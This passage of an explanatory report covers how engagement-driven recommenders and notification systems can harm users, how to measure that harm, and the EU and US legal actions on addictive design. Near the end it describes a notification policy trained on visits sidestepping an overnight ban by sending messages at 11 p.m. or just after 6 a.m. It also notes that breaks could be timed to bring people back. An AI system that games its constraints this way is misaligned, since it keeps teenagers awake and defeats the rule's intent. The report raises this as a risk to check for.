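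Hohnhold and O'Brien say the practical difficulty is measuring long-term effects while making timely decisions. A surrogate is an early measure used to predict a later outcome. Engineers use old data to learn how early behaviour relates to the outcome, then apply that relationship to the early results of a new experiment.

Suppose that, in old data, each extra visit in the second week goes with 10 more visits over the following year, and each opt-out goes with 40 fewer. For every 1,000 users, a new policy produces 12 extra visits in the second week and 4 extra opt-outs. The predicted effect over the year is

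(12 × 10) − (4 × 40) = −40 visits

The early visits alone would have favoured the policy, but the prediction with both surrogates is against it.

The prediction is right only if the surrogates capture every way the policy affects the outcome and the old relationship between the surrogates and the outcome still holds under the new policy. A policy that annoyed people without making them opt out would break the first condition. Thumbtack's notification system may have broken the second, because the messages that raised its same-day signal tended to produce fewer bookings.

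A company can use a permanent holdout group to check its surrogates. If they predict that a year of changes will increase visits by 3 per cent, the company can compare that figure with the actual difference in visits between the holdout group and other users. The result comes too late for that year's decisions, but it shows whether to trust the surrogates the following year.

### What to monitor besides engagement

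A system that increases engagement can still leave users worse off, so a company needs measures that could show this.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and deleted apps | Annoyance strong enough to act on | The rate falls once the most annoyed people have left |
| A survey the next day, asking whether people regret their time on the app | Sessions that people wish had been shorter | Few people answer |
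| Use between midnight and 6 a.m. | Lost sleep | Some people work at night |
| How often people reopen the app soon after closing it | Compulsive checking | People also do this during a conversation |
| Each of these for minors and for heavy users | Harm that an average conceals | Many accounts give the wrong age |

The groups in the last row matter because very different results can have the same average. If late-night use rises by an average of one minute per person, everyone may be staying up a minute longer, or 2 per cent of users may be staying up 50 minutes longer. The second case is much more worrying, and it is plausible because Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems are concentrated in a minority.

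Companies should define heavy users by how much they used the service before the release. If a new policy turns light users into heavy ones, a comparison of heavy users based on later use will cover different kinds of people in the groups with and without the policy.

It also helps to keep at least one of these measures out of the reward, so that it remains an independent check.

Finally, the company has to decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a rise in night-time use if revenue also rises. Stopping may not undo the harm, since the effects of X's algorithmic feed and of the celebrity bedtime videos persisted afterwards.

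### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for such harm. IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains that platforms must avoid "systemic risks", which include harm to minors, effects on mental health and disrupted sleep, although the Act does not directly ban addictive design.

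Two articles of the Act apply most directly to recommenders. Article 34 requires a platform to diligently assess the risks from its design and operation every year, and before it releases a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the European Commission's latest case against TikTok, under both articles, also has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds.

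A company can therefore break the law by failing to investigate a risk, even if no one proves that a particular user was harmed. A/B tests that measured only clicks and visits would be weak evidence of a diligent assessment.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against these platforms. In February 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* listed push notifications among the features at issue, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and the personalised recommender. PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that investigators were concerned about minors' use at night and how often people reopened the app. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates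 the Law*.

On 10 July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, again including push notifications (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It accuses their owner, Meta, of disregarding information about how long minors spent on the apps at night. It also considers Meta's protections too weak, because people can easily dismiss the time-management tools, even those on by default for teenagers, and parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill.

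The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Better tools have some experimental support, since Allcott and colleagues' optional time limits reduced use by 16 per cent. But whether breaks are "effective" depends on their goal, and a system trained like Saig and Rosenfeld's would time them so that people came back more often. The case for changing the recommender is less certain. The largest experiment with alternative feeds did not make users happier, though most of those feeds had a different aim.

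The European Commission's case of 6 November concerns what TikTok recommends rather than how it keeps people scrolling. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin, officials told reporters that the case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

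The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Each video might be harmless alone, but they thought the damage came from repetition. A system that scores one video at a time can easily miss this kind of harm. A policy that plans over sequences of recommendations could detect it, but would avoid it only if its reward counted the harm.

Martin reports that the investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also used TikTok's internal documents and data, and one official said they did not need the exact algorithm. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to the tests, but this also prevents independent researchers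 from repeating them.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what people explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would help someone who keeps watching videos they wish they could avoid. TikTok would also have much less data, since most people seldom state their preferences, and it would have to keep acting on their requests for longer than it does now.

TikTok also rejected the November findings. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes a company representative who called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct control over what they see. In mid-November, TikTok still had to respond formally.

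All these findings are preliminary. Meta and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. If it decides that they did, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

Critics disagree about whether the Commission has gone too far or not far enough. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case "contestable" and describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. Dittmer, drawing on research by Amnesty International, argues that the Act works too slowly because regulators have to prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow. Clearer rules would also help engineers, who can't easily turn "less engagement-oriented" into a reward or a constraint.

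The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

### Limits on feeds and overnight notifications in US states

Some US states have chosen specific rules instead of a general duty to assess risk. A 2024 California law requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed" (broadly, one that selects posts using information about the user). It also requires consent for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., and during school hours on weekdays from September to May. New York passed a similar law the same year, covering personalised feeds and notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The New York law takes effect only after the state's attorney general issues final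 rules, which had only been proposed as of September 2025.

A lawsuit soon challenged California's law under the US Constitution's protection of free speech. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the limits on notifications, partly because they applied to social media but not to other services, such as sports websites, whose notifications could wake a child just as easily. The judge left the main limits on feeds in place. In September 2025 a federal appeals court largely agreed about the feeds, but blocked a separate rule requiring platforms to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

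An overnight ban is easy to build into a notification system by allowing only the null action, sending nothing, during those hours. But the ban does not change the reward. If the reward is based on visits, the policy may make up for those lost overnight by sending more messages at 11 p.m., when they could still keep a teenager awake, or a burst of them just after 6 a.m. A company would therefore need to check how minors' late-night use changes after the ban, as well as whether overnight notifications have stopped.
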